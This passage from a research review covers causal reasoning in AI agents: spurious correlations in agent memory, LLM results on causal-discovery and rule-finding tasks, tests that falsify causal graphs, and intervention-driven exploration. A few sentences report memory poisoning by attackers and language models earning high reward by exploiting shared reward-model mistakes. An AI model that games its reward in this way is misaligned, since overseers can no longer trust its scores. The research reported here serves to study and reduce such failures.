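A recorded common cause can link a memory to an action. In a simulated household, a "heat something and put it away" task leads the agent to retrieve old records that mention a microwave, and also makes going to the microwave the right action. The agent may then go to the microwave whenever a retrieved record mentions one. The common cause can also be missing from the records, as when a user has a preference that nobody wrote down. If the outcome of an attempt affects whether the agent stores it, the stored records are selected on a common effect, as they were for the delivery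 robot that archived only its completed trips.

An error stored in an agent's memory lasts longer than a mistake in a single conversation, and it can prevent its own correction. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain request to a piece of software always fails. The agent then avoids the request, so it never sees the request succeed.

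An error can also produce records that seem to support it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. A faulty rule shapes what the agent does, the agent stores a record of what it did, and it later infers the same rule from that record. Deleting the rule is not enough, because the records it influenced remain.

Good evidence supports the first part of this loop, in which stored errors harm later work. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared a driving agent's performance when its memory held its own actions and when correct actions replaced them. The difference appeared immediately. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memory of an agent that answers questions about long conversations that include images. Distorted records raised the agent's failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the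 distorted record. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the distortions were still in memory.

The evidence for the rest of the loop is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that faulty rules tended to follow earlier faulty rules, but this is only a correlation. They also tested an agent that keeps records of past attempts, works out new guidance for each task and then discards that guidance. Across three sets of tasks and three models, its average success rate was 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for an agent that stored only records and 49.0% for one that stored only inferred rules. In a more direct comparison, which changed only whether the agent kept its guidance, discarding it raised the success rate in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28.0 points. Error reproduction could explain this, but the rules may instead have been right for one task and wrong for the next.

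### More accurate and more easily misled

*The Trap of Trajectory* measured the benefit and the risk of memory. The table shows results for one model, Qwen3.6-27B, on household tasks. The last three columns give the rate of spurious reasoning on tasks designed to trigger each pattern, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

| Memory system | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Recorded common cause | Unrecorded common cause | Selection |
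|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 11% | 7% | 16% |
| Mem0 | 64% | 45% | 68% | 38% |
| G-Memory | 69% | 48% | 74% | 42% |
| A-Mem | 76% | 40% | 62% | 33% |
| AriGraph | 86% | 53% | 77% | 46% |

Every memory system made the agent more accurate but also much more prone to spurious reasoning. Some of that increase is expected, because an agent without a memory has no misleading records to follow. Retrieval selects records by similarity, and a misleading record can be as similar to the task as a useful one, so retrieving fewer records would drop some useful records along with the misleading ones. However, accuracy and spurious reasoning did not always rise together, since A-Mem was more accurate than Mem0 and less often misled.

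Unrecorded common causes did the most harm in this table, but the category may include correlations with other explanations. The benchmark's program builds a causal graph from the order of events and the structure of the records, then looks for variables that are correlated without a directed path between them. If it finds no recorded common cause, it attributes the correlation to an unrecorded one. A pair could also get this label because the graph is missing an arrow, although the program checks its candidates with further independence tests.

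The paper also proposes a correction, called CAMEL, that works both when the agent stores a record and when it retrieves one. Memory systems often represent each record as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Records written at the same step share a context, such as standing at the kitchen counter, and this context affects all their embeddings in roughly the same way. CAMEL subtracts the average embedding μ of the step from each new embedding h:

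$$\tilde{h} = h - \mu$$

Suppose an embedding had just two numbers, one for content and one for place, and the agent wrote three records at the counter: (1, 5), (−1, 5) and (0, 5). Their average is (0, 5), and subtracting it leaves (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0). Coming from the same counter is then no longer enough to make a later query match these records. The subtraction would also remove any useful content that all three had in common. To avoid selection, CAMEL decides whether to store a record by how much it differs from existing ones, regardless of whether the attempt succeeded.

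At retrieval, CAMEL identifies directions in which embeddings vary much more between steps than within them, since these probably reflect context. It then computes how much each record's match with the query would change if the query shifted slightly in those directions, and ranks the records with the most stable matches first.

With G-Memory and a Llama 4 model, CAMEL raised accuracy on the household tasks from 83% to 91%. Spurious reasoning fell from 42% to 23% for recorded common causes, from 58% to 38% for unrecorded ones and from 34% to 16% for selection. Attackers who knew the method could lower accuracy by planting suitable records, though not below that of an agent with no memory.

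### Finding what activates a detector

Agents that can experiment have a chance to correct a false belief before they store it. Developmental psychologists study this skill in children with a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. The machine follows either an OR rule, where any one of these objects is enough, or an AND rule, where all of them must be present. The player chooses which objects to test and then names the active objects and the rule.

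Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave this task to six language models and 102 adults. With four objects, there were 32 possible answers. The table shows how often the adults and each model found both the rule and the exact set of objects. For each rule, there were 51 adults and 24 trials per model.

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
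| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 4% | 46% |

AND rules are harder because single objects never light up the machine. If objects A and B light it up together, the cause could be A, B or the combination, and finding out takes more tests. Adults gradually moved from testing single objects to testing pairs, and GPT-5 changed in a partly similar way. Adults used an average of 11.2 tests to solve an AND rule, and GPT-5 used 10.4.

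GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally stayed below the best human players, but they chose those players for their perfect answers, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. Another 102 adults only watched someone else's tests. They identified the objects under an AND rule 45% of the time, compared with 69% for adults who chose their own tests.

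Newer models have done better still. In *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026), which used a different causal puzzle, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded every time and needed about 9 attempts, while people succeeded 65% of the time and needed about 20. But all the models did better on one causal structure than another, whereas people did about equally well on both.

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always solved the standard AND and OR rules. They then changed the rule without warning after the model had activated the detector a set number of times. In the hardest version, which had five objects, the detector first needed two particular objects and later needed the other three. The model gave the right answer in 35 of 50 episodes. In eight of the 15 failures, it kept testing after the change and then named all five objects.

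A written plan told the model to test single objects, then combinations, then to review and verify its hypothesis. The plan improved the model's reasoning after the rule changed. In episodes where the model saw evidence of the new rule, accuracy rose from 73% to 94%. But overall accuracy was 68%, slightly lower than without the plan, because the model more often stopped right after the activation that triggered the change, when its answer fitted everything it had seen. When Alderete and colleagues added a monitor that alerted the model to signs of a changed rule, overall accuracy rose to 90%. This help depended on designers already knowing that rules might change. Similar monitors did not reliably help when the detector worked only 70% of the time or when the order of the objects mattered.

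### Looking only for agreement

A player with a hypothesis can test a case that should work if the hypothesis is right, or one that should fail. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence that supports what one already believes. The psychologist Peter Wason studied it in 1960 by telling people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and letting them propose other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers in increasing order" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits. They would discover their mistake only by testing a triple that their guess rules out, such as 1, 2, 3, which also fits because the rule was any increasing numbers.

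Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven language models a similar game with various rules and up to 45 turns. For each model, they divided the number of tests that should fail under its current guess by the number that should succeed. The ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model mostly tested cases that should succeed under its guess. At 0.14, about one test in eight could show that a guess was too narrow. In Wason's study, the ratio was 1.79 for people whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for the others.

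Models with higher ratios tended to find more rules, but the ratio doesn't fully explain their success. Qwen3-32B found 33% of the rules when it answered directly and 41% when it reasoned first, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A test that is expected to succeed can also be useful. If the true rule is "each number is two more than the last", someone who guesses "increasing even numbers" will discover the mistake by trying 2, 4, 8, which fits the guess but not the rule. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which dates back to a 1987 work by Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha, and answer that the hidden rules in their game are generally broad.

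Two instructions developed for people also helped models. One is to build a triple opposite to the last one in some respect. The other is to look for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. Across the six models that reasoned before answering, average success rose from 42% to 56%. Models that answered directly benefited little or not at all.

Training can also change this tendency. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed under the "opposites" instruction, then removed the instruction. The model got better at the number game and at the detector task, which it had not trained on. They also gave it competition maths problems, told it when its answer was wrong, and let it try again up to five times. It eventually solved 60% of one set of problems, compared with 33% before the training. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the gains in maths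 were too small to rule out chance.

A habit of testing can preserve a false belief, but looking at contrary evidence does not always remove it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave search agents a wrong hypothesis before they looked for evidence, which cut one agent's accuracy by 43.5 points. Telling agents to open more sources against the hypothesis did not necessarily improve their answers. When the hypothesis came from a user, the agents may have trusted the user, so confirmation bias may not explain the whole drop.

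### Testing one thing at a time

Even an agent that looks for contrary evidence can choose an experiment that doesn't answer its question. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could find the direct causes of an outcome by buying observations and experiments on a limited budget. The variables had meaningless names, so the models could not rely on what they had read. If A affects the outcome only through B, changing A still changes the outcome, which makes A look like a direct cause. A controlled experiment, which holds B fixed while A changes, shows that it isn't one.

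Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when Liu and colleagues gave it data from controlled experiments, but in only 9 of 15 when the other variables had been free to vary. When it was shown the graph and designed its own experiments, it ran no controlled ones. Across all models, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors to collecting evidence and few to interpreting it. But their method assigns each error to the earliest step that went wrong, so it can't show whether an agent that never ran the right test would have misread the result.

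Increasing the agent's budget 125-fold raised the share of exactly correct answers from 17% to 78%, mainly because the agent tested more variables. It still ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of episodes. Limiting how much data the agent could buy at once raised the share of episodes with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%, and the share of correct answers from 21% to 64%.

Three models ran no controlled experiments until they were given a written five-step procedure. They then ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode and reached 87%, 73% and 40% accuracy. Three other models ran controlled experiments without being told to. Of these, GPT-6 Astra was right every time, but the other two reached only 60% and 53% accuracy.

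## How can one tell that a learned causal model is wrong?

The people who set those causal puzzles could grade every answer because they knew the true causes, which an agent in a new environment does not. Its causal model can still be tested, because a causal graph has implications that data may contradict. Some tests need only data the agent already has, while others need new interventions.

### Independences that a graph implies

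A causal graph implies that once we know a variable's direct causes, the variable is independent of everything else that it doesn't influence. A program can list these independences and check each one in the data.

The grid world in which a program wrongly inferred that keys improve health provides an example. In a simplified version, the key and the food lie side by side, and the agent's log has one line for each trip there. One graph has an arrow from key to health, and the other has an arrow from food to health. In both, the agent's route determines whether it picks up the key and whether it eats. The first graph implies that eating makes no difference to health among trips with the key or among trips without it. The second implies that the key makes no difference to health among trips with a meal or among trips without one.

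| What the agent took | Trips | Trips on which health rose |
|---|---|---|
| Key and food | 50 | 45 |
| Neither | 50 | 5 |
| Food only | 5 | 5 |

Without the last row, the data can't rule out either graph. The agent always ate when it had the key and never ate when it didn't, so there are no trips with only one of the two to compare. More trips of the same two kinds would not help, no matter how many.

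The five meals eaten without a key change this. Among trips without a key, health rose on all 5 trips with a meal but on only 5 of the 50 without one. If eating made no difference, the probability that all five meals would fall on trips where health rose would be about 1 in 14,000, so the data refute the first graph. They are consistent with the second graph, because among trips with a meal, health rose on 45 of 50 with the key and 5 of 5 without it, a difference well within chance.

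A third graph, with arrows to health from both food and key, would also pass, because it implies no independence among the three variables. Such tests expose missing arrows but not superfluous ones. To find a superfluous arrow, one has to check whether the key still helps predict health when the food is known. If it doesn't, one can conclude that the arrow from key to health is false, but only by assuming faithfulness.

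### How many violations are too many?

Even a correct graph usually fails some of these checks on real data. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023), the data violated 8% of the independences implied by an accepted graph of protein signalling, 50% for an accepted graph of car design, and 22% for a graph based on the structure of a cloud service. The tests were supposed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Hidden common causes may explain some of the excess. The tests also contribute to it, because no general-purpose independence test keeps to its stated error rate on every kind of data.

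Eulig and colleagues therefore compare the graph with random versions of itself. They keep the pattern of arrows and shuffle the names of the variables, so every version implies the same number of independences of the same complexity. The p-value is the share of shuffled graphs that have no more violations than the original. If the p-value is above 0.05, they call the graph falsified because it fits no better than a random one. All three real graphs passed, with average p-values of about 0.03 or less.

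They also calculate how many of the shuffled graphs are equivalent to the original, since equivalent graphs pass or fail together. In the chain from rain to wet pavement to falls, the three names can go in six orders, and the two with wet pavement in the middle imply the same independence. A third of the shuffled graphs therefore fit as well as the original whatever the data, so the test is inconclusive. Larger graphs usually have a smaller share of equivalent versions.

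To measure the test's power, Eulig and colleagues imitated experts who knew the arrows among some of the variables and guessed the rest. In simulations with 10 to 30 variables, the average p-value exceeded 1% when the expert knew the arrows among at most 60% of the variables. On the real datasets, it exceeded 5% when the expert knew them among at most 80%. The true graphs in the simulations passed on average, except for some with ten variables and only ten records. A correct graph can fail for lack of data because it has to do better than its shuffled versions to pass.

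A graph that passes is, in their words, "corroborated (but not verified)", and doing better than random is only weak evidence that the graph is correct. The evidence is even weaker if the graph was learned from the same data, because the discovery algorithm may have chosen it to match the same independences that the test checks.

The tests an algorithm runs while building a graph can still reveal a problem if they conflict with the finished graph. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) scores how well the PC algorithm's output fits these tests. In simulations, the score roughly indicated how far the output was from the true graph. When the algorithm's assumptions were false, the score levelled off at a lower value as the sample grew, because more data can't correct a false assumption.

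### Agreement across sets of variables

Another way to expose a false assumption is to run the same algorithm on different subsets of the variables and check whether the resulting graphs could all describe one system. Faller, Vankadara and colleagues call this property self-compatibility (*Self-Compatibility*, 2024).

A clash can arise in the drug example, where higher doses for sicker patients exactly hid the drug's benefit. Given data on severity, dose and symptoms, the PC algorithm wrongly infers an arrow from dose to severity. If the pharmacy's stock also affects the dose, the algorithm can be given data on severity, dose and stock instead. It then correctly identifies the dose as a collider and infers an arrow from severity to dose, which contradicts the first result.

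Ordinary cross-validation would miss this error because it holds out some of the patients, and the cancellation is the same in every group of patients. The error shows up only when the set of variables changes.

Faller and colleagues turn the idea into a score. They count the pairs of variables for which the graphs contradict each other about a causal effect, and divide by the number of pairs for which any graph has a testable implication. They tried it on 100 simulated datasets that met the assumptions of RCD, a discovery algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. Even on these datasets, many of the graphs contradicted each other. The score had a correlation of 0.52 with the number of errors in the full graph, after adjustment for the number of arrows in the true graph. When they used the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm, they picked the better one for 68% of the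 datasets and the worse one for 28%.

A correlation of 0.52 makes the score useful for comparing methods but not for showing that a graph is correct, and Faller and colleagues give no threshold for an acceptable score. The score also applies to the algorithm, not to any particular graph. An algorithm might find the right graph for the full set of variables and still produce a graph that contradicts it when run on a subset.

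An algorithm can also be wrong without contradicting itself. Faller and colleagues describe one that ranks variables by a fixed measure, draws an arrow from each variable to all those after it, and adds a hidden common cause for every pair. Its results never contradict each other, because graphs with so many hidden causes don't determine the size of any effect. Similarly, a program that sorts variables by variance would never reverse an arrow when run on different subsets of the variables, even if a poor choice of units had reversed the whole order.

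*Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out* (Schkoda, 2024) tests a causal discovery algorithm by running it on subsets of the variables. The algorithm learns one graph from data without variable X and another from data without variable Y. Together, the two graphs often imply how X and Y should be related, even though neither dataset contains both. One can then check this prediction against the full data. In simulations, larger prediction errors were associated with less accurate graphs.

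### What a single fault can reveal

A breakdown can provide evidence that normal records lack, as the meals without a key did. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) describes a test for which one abnormal record can be enough to reject a graph. The basic version also requires a set of normal records and the name of the variable where the fault began.

Suppose a computer's fan fails, the processor overheats and the machine slows down. Only the fan has stopped working as usual, since the low speed is normal for such a hot processor. But if the graph has no arrow from temperature to speed, the low speed has no explanation.

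For each variable, the program estimates the probability of a value at least as extreme as the one recorded, given the variable's direct causes in the graph. It writes this probability as e<sup>−S</sup>, where S is the outlier score. If the graph is right, the scores of the variables that still work normally are independent and follow a known distribution. With L such variables and a largest score of S<sub>max</sub>, the p-value is

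$$p = 1 - \left(1 - e^{-S_{\max}}\right)^L$$

In a graph of 20 variables with one fault, L is 19. If only one normal record in 1,000 shows a speed this low, then p = 1 − 0.999<sup>19</sup> = 0.019, and the test rejects the graph at the 5% level. If one in 100 does, p is 0.17 and the test does not reject the graph. Another version of the test adds up all the scores, which works better when a graph has many errors and the fault is only moderately severe.

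Reversed arrows are harder to detect. An outlier tends to weaken as it spreads, so a reversed arrow makes a weak outlier appear to cause a strong one, which rarely happens. In a linear Gaussian system, the effect's score tends to be at most ρ² times the cause's, where ρ is their correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, a cause with a score of 10 should produce an effect with a score of 2.5 or less. If the arrow is reversed, the score appears to rise by at least 7.5 from cause to effect, which has a probability of about 0.0006. With a correlation of 0.9, the rise may be only 1.9, which has a probability of 0.15 and is weak evidence of a mistake. Mistakes confined to variables that the fault never reached produce no evidence.

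Orchard and colleagues ran the test on 200 random graphs with 20 variables, using 1,000 normal records and one abnormal one. It rejected true graphs no more often than intended, and it rejected false graphs more often when they had more errors. Stronger faults and additional abnormal records increased its power. Its power was slightly lower when the number of faults was known but their location was not. Whoever runs the test must select the abnormal record based on a known fault, because selecting it for its odd values would bias the result.

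They also examined an online shop made of many small programs that call one another. Engineers often assume that reversing the map of these calls gives the causal graph of delays. In the permutation test, this graph did better than random, but the outlier tests rejected it for almost every fault under heavy traffic. Both results can be correct, because a graph can be better than random and still be wrong. They also tested a laboratory device with light sensors, whose causal graph should be accurate. There, a simpler form of the outlier test rejected the graph no more often than its stated error rate. The full form rejected it slightly more often, perhaps because it has to estimate how each variable depends on its causes.

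The tests also differed on graphs that an algorithm had learned from the data. The outlier tests rejected more of these graphs as their errors increased, while most of them scored better than random on the permutation test.

### Predicting the result of a new intervention

The most direct test is to change something in a way the training data do not cover and compare the result with the model's prediction. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (Kraus, 2026) simulates a plate that softens with heat and with moisture. Some models were trained on weather in which warm air was almost always dry, with a correlation of −0.998 between temperature and moisture. Their error was 3.6% in a familiar climate, but in a hot and humid climate it averaged 16.9% and reached 41.5%. Models trained on tests that set temperature and moisture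 separately stayed within 3.2%. The first group had attributed effects to the wrong variable, and their small error in the familiar climate did not reveal this.

World models for robots can fail in the same way. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) started a simulated running robot from the same state many times, applied different actions, and compared their real effects on its speed with a model's predictions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no effect, three versions of one model scored between −6.3 and −3.4. Yet the robot's current speed could be read from the models' internal states, and the predicted overall change in those states closely resembled the real one. Only the part of the change that represented speed was wrong, so a general measure of prediction error would not have revealed the fault. Models of a second type scored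 about zero.

Low reward error also doesn't show that a model predicts the effects of actions well. Vakalis compared five sizes of another world model, all of which had small reward errors. The largest had one of the lowest reward errors, but it made the worst predictions of how actions changed the robot's movement, and it performed very badly when it used those predictions to plan. This comparison covers one task and five closely related models.

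A model can predict the effects of actions well without having the right causal structure. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) simulated four objects in a ring, along with three irrelevant variables that were correlated with the agent's actions in training. Each action moved one object, which then disturbed the next. They ran the simulator twice from the same saved state, with and without the action, so any difference had to come from the action. The model with the most accurate predictions had no component that identified which object an action moved first. Another model had to choose a single variable that each action affected first, and it chose an irrelevant one in every test case. The paired runs revealed this mistake by showing which object moved first, but the average prediction error did not reveal it.

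A well-chosen subset of the possible interventions may be enough to test a causal model. Acharya, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2018) proved in *Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions* that, for n variables, a number of interventions proportional to log n can distinguish a correct model from one that is clearly wrong under some intervention. Doubling the number of variables therefore adds only a fixed number of interventions. The proof assumes that the graph is already known, so it covers errors in the mechanisms but not in the arrows. It also assumes that each variable has few direct causes and that hidden confounding is limited.

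A failed prediction counts against a model only if it is clear what the intervention was. Suppose an agent picks up a key to test whether keys raise health, and its route takes it past the food. If health rises, the result does not support the arrow from key to health, because the agent changed two things. If health falls, a defender of that arrow could blame something else that happened on the way. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) requires a modeller to state which action counts as which intervention, because otherwise no result can falsify the model.

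### Disagreement as a warning sign

When an agent can make only a few interventions, it needs to know which parts of its model to doubt. One common method is to train several models and see where they disagree. Volodin and colleagues trained models on five different subsets of the agent's history and treated an arrow as uncertain if the models' predictions differed. Using this measure to choose which arrows to test worked better than choosing at random, but using it to choose variables worked only about as well as chance.

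Disagreement between copies of a model is most reliable as a warning of error close to the training data. Vakalis trained five copies of a world model from different random starting points and ranked situations by how much the copies disagreed. When the robot acted much as it had in training, this ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the ranking by actual error. When it acted at random, the correlation was 0.03, so the warning failed in unfamiliar conditions, where an agent needs it most. Results for other models were better. Across a range of familiar and unfamiliar situations, the correlation was 0.78 for one type of model and 0.42 for another. For a different robot model, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between disagreement and the error of whole simulated runs.

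Models that make the same mistake do not disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a formula for this, derived for AI judges that score answers. If J judges have errors of variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected disagreement is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

If five judges make independent errors, each with a variance of 1, their disagreement is 0.8 and their average score has a mean squared error of 0.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.08, but the mean squared error rises to 0.92. The judges then look far more trustworthy even though their average is much less accurate. The shared error can't be detected from their scores alone, so someone has to compare the scores with an outside standard.

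Models trained on subsets of one agent's history are likely to share errors. If the agent never ate without a key, no subset contains such a meal, and all five models can contain the same false arrow. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reports a similar limit for reward models. Combining several reward models made it harder for a language model to earn high scores by exploiting their mistakes, especially when the reward models had been trained separately from the start. But some exploits still worked because all the reward models had the same weakness.

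## How can an agent correct its causal model by experimenting?

Comparing copies of a model won't reveal a false arrow that they all contain. The agent needs a kind of data it hasn't collected yet, such as a meal eaten without a key. Volodin and colleagues reward the agent for finding such data.

In this method, the agent first acts at random, and a program fits a causal graph to the resulting records. The program uses this graph to compute an intervention reward, which encourages behaviour that could prove the graph wrong. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent on this reward, and the trained agent collects new records. The program then fits a new graph to the old and new records, and the process repeats.

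### Three ways to reward a refutation

One version of the reward targets a single arrow. If the graph says that raising f<sub>i</sub> raises f<sub>j</sub>, the agent receives

$$R = f_i - f_j$$

The agent's reward is highest when f<sub>i</sub> is high and f<sub>j</sub> is low, which should be hard to bring about if the arrow is real. For the false arrow from keys to health, that means holding keys while health is low. (If the graph says that f<sub>i</sub> lowers f<sub>j</sub>, the reward is f<sub>i</sub> + f<sub>j</sub>.) Seeking this reward produces records that the next graph has to fit, but a high reward doesn't refute the arrow by itself, since health also falls with time.

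Another version asks the agent to set a variable to a chosen value x:

$$R = -|f_i - x| - d$$

Here d measures how far the averages and variances of the variables have moved since the previous policy. The −d term is meant to keep everything else the same, as a clean intervention would, but it failed because the agent found new behaviors that produced the same statistics. Replacing −d with a scaled-down copy of the previous reward worked better.

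The last version pays the agent for the model's prediction errors:

$$R = \sum_i \left(f_i^t - \hat f_i^t\right)^2$$

where f̂ is the model's prediction. Nobody has to choose an arrow or a variable to test. This reward also follows directly from the minimax definition of the correct graph. The agent searches for the worst policy, and the program then searches for the best graph.

The example with two doors shows how the loop can work. When the far door is 11 steps away, random behaviour leads the program to rely almost entirely on the spurious signal. The resulting model is almost exactly right at the near door but predicts hardly any reward at the far door, where its error is close to 1. An agent rewarded for prediction errors therefore learns to walk to the far door. If half of the old and new episodes combined end there, the same regression gives the true cause a weight of 0.91 and the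 spurious signal 0.18. If only a tenth do, both signals get a weight of 0.53, so the agent has to collect enough new data to outweigh the old.

### Results in the key-and-food world

In the two harder maps, the intervention rewards led to the correct graph more often than random behaviour or the ordinary reward, which had hardly ever done so. Agents trained on the intervention rewards opened a chest to get rid of the key before they ate.

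On the fixed map, Volodin and colleagues ran each method ten times with 0, 5 or 20 rounds of intervention. With the arrow-based and error-based rewards, more rounds reduced the median number of episodes needed to find the true causes of health, and the error-based reward did best. On the largest map, the program never found the correct graph without interventions, and it succeeded more often with more of them.

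The other two rewards depend on the program choosing the right arrow or variable as its target. Once it had done so, it quickly found the correct graph. But these rewards stopped producing useful behaviour with more variables or a more complex world, so Volodin and colleagues did not test them extensively on the largest map.

Volodin and colleagues also chose the agent's variables by hand, so it never had to work out that keys and food were the things to track. The results show that the loop can remove a known false arrow from a causal model of a small world, but they provide little evidence about how it would perform where nobody has supplied the right variables.

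### When noise looks like ignorance

A reward for prediction error can also attract an agent to things that no model could predict. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that some curiosity rewards may not fade as the agent learns, because they don't distinguish random noise from what the agent has yet to learn. Suppose a lamp flickers on and off at random. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 at every step, however long the agent watches. A hundred steps in front of the lamp bring a total reward of 25, while a trip that exposes a false arrow in the agent's causal model might bring a reward of 1, and only once.

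*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) instead rewards the agent for uncertainty about the arrows. The reward is the sum of their entropies, so an arrow that the agent considers 50% likely adds 1 bit and one it considers 99% likely adds only 0.08. The agent stops getting reward from the lamp once it is sure that nothing in its model controls the lamp. However, an agent that is confident in a false belief has little reason to test it. If the agent has always had a key when it ate, it may be almost certain that keys matter, and a reward for error would then be more useful.

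### Which inputs did the expert use?

An imitator has a narrower problem, which is to find out which of its inputs caused the expert's actions. With n inputs there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible answers, or more than a billion for the 30 variables that de Haan and colleagues extracted from each image of Pong. They don't train a separate policy for every answer. They train a single network that accepts a list G of zeros and ones, where a zero switches the corresponding input off:

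$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\; G])$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of the two lists. During training the program keeps drawing new random lists, so the network learns to imitate the expert as well as it can from any subset of inputs. Switching off the brake light input then gives a policy that has to rely on the pedestrian.

The demonstrations aren't enough to determine which list is right, because the brake light predicts the expert's braking so well. De Haan and colleagues therefore gather new evidence in one of two ways.

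One is to let the policies act and record the total reward, or return, of each episode. A linear regression of the returns on G gives every input a weight w<sub>i</sub>, and the program then tries inputs with high weights more often:

$$p(G) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i G_i\Big)$$

Suppose a car earns 100 when its policy uses only the pedestrian, 40 when it uses the pedestrian and the brake light, and 10 when it uses the light alone or neither. The regression gives the pedestrian a weight of 60 and the light a weight of −30, so the search selects the pedestrian alone.

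The other way is to ask the expert what they would do in the situations where the policies for different lists disagree most, such as an empty road with the brake light on. The program then scores each list by how well its policy matches the expert's answers.

De Haan and colleagues tested both searches on tasks in which the imitator could see the expert's previous action. The search by returns found the true causes in MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill, and in Hopper, where the imitator controls a one-legged robot. Within tens of episodes, it performed almost as well as an imitator without the misleading input. GAIL, a rival method that trains the imitator to act in ways a second network can't distinguish from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. In the Atari games, the search by returns matched an imitator without the misleading input in two of three games and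 helped in the third, while GAIL never did better than chance.

Asking the expert questions worked less well. It revealed the right causes in MountainCar and Hopper with far fewer questions than DAgger, an established method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations the imitator reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of questions in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to earn a similar reward. But asking questions closed only part of the performance gap, and it didn't help in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward. In Pong, for example, a policy could agree with the expert on nearly every frame and still miss the ball.

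Both searches can only switch whole inputs on or off, so they work less well when one input mixes a cause with a distraction. De Haan and colleagues showed this by replacing each of MountainCar's three input numbers with a mixture of all three. The reward fell from −137 to −145 with the search by returns and from −140 to −165 with expert questions. If an agent sees images, it needs a second network to separate them into distinct variables first. In the Atari games, that network lowered performance even without a misleading input.

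### Changing only the starting state

Sometimes the imitator cannot access rewards or question the expert. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present a method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that requires control only over how each demonstration begins. They put the system into a randomly chosen state and let the expert take over.

For each input, the program then looks for a state variable, such as the pedestrian's position, that is related both to the input at the first step and to the expert's actions over the next few steps. If it finds none, it hides the input from the imitator.

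At the first step of a drive, the variables don't yet have a shared past. Later, earlier events correlate the brake light with the pedestrian. At the start, only the way someone set up the scene could link them, and a random starting state breaks that link. A light that shows the previous action has none to show at the first step, so it is unrelated to the state and the program hides it.

Pfrommer and colleagues proved that, with unlimited demonstrations, the method almost never hides an input that the expert uses. The proof assumes that the expert follows the same rule throughout, reacts within a fixed number of steps and uses only inputs that reflect the underlying state. But the method can keep inputs that the expert ignores. For example, it would keep a speedometer even if the driver never looked at it, because the speedometer and the driver's braking both depend on the car's speed.

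They tested the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a two-jointed arm that reaches for a target. A coloured mark in the corner of the image showed the previous action. Hiding the inputs chosen by the program worked much better than ordinary behavioural cloning. On the cart, it did almost as well as an imitator whose images had the mark painted over by hand. A gap remained on the arm, probably because the network that turned images into variables had not separated those variables cleanly. Both tests ran in simulators, where it is easy to start from any state and read the true variables.

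### Better graphs or more varied data?

Volodin and colleagues' loop improves the data and the graph together, so it can't show which of them an agent benefits from. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, tried to separate the two. The demonstrations came from simulated teams that had to open two doors in order, reach goals without colliding, or pass each other in a narrow corridor. Each team member followed an expert policy but sometimes acted at random:

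$$P_\sigma(a \mid s) = (1 - \sigma)\,\pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid s) + \sigma\,\zeta(a)$$

Here s is the state, a is the action and ζ is a random choice made independently of the state. With σ = 0.25, one action in four is random. Like the randomness in the dose in the drug example, this noise means that the records include different actions in the same situation. A discovery program inferred a causal graph from each set of records. Most of the world models used the graph to set the weight of each input, but one model, AWM, received no graph.

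More noise led to better graphs in all three tasks. It also led to better predictions when the agents later acted in deliberately unhelpful ways, with errors up to about a hundred times smaller. Ghosh derived an upper limit on the error that is proportional to 1/√σ, so quadrupling the noise halves that limit.

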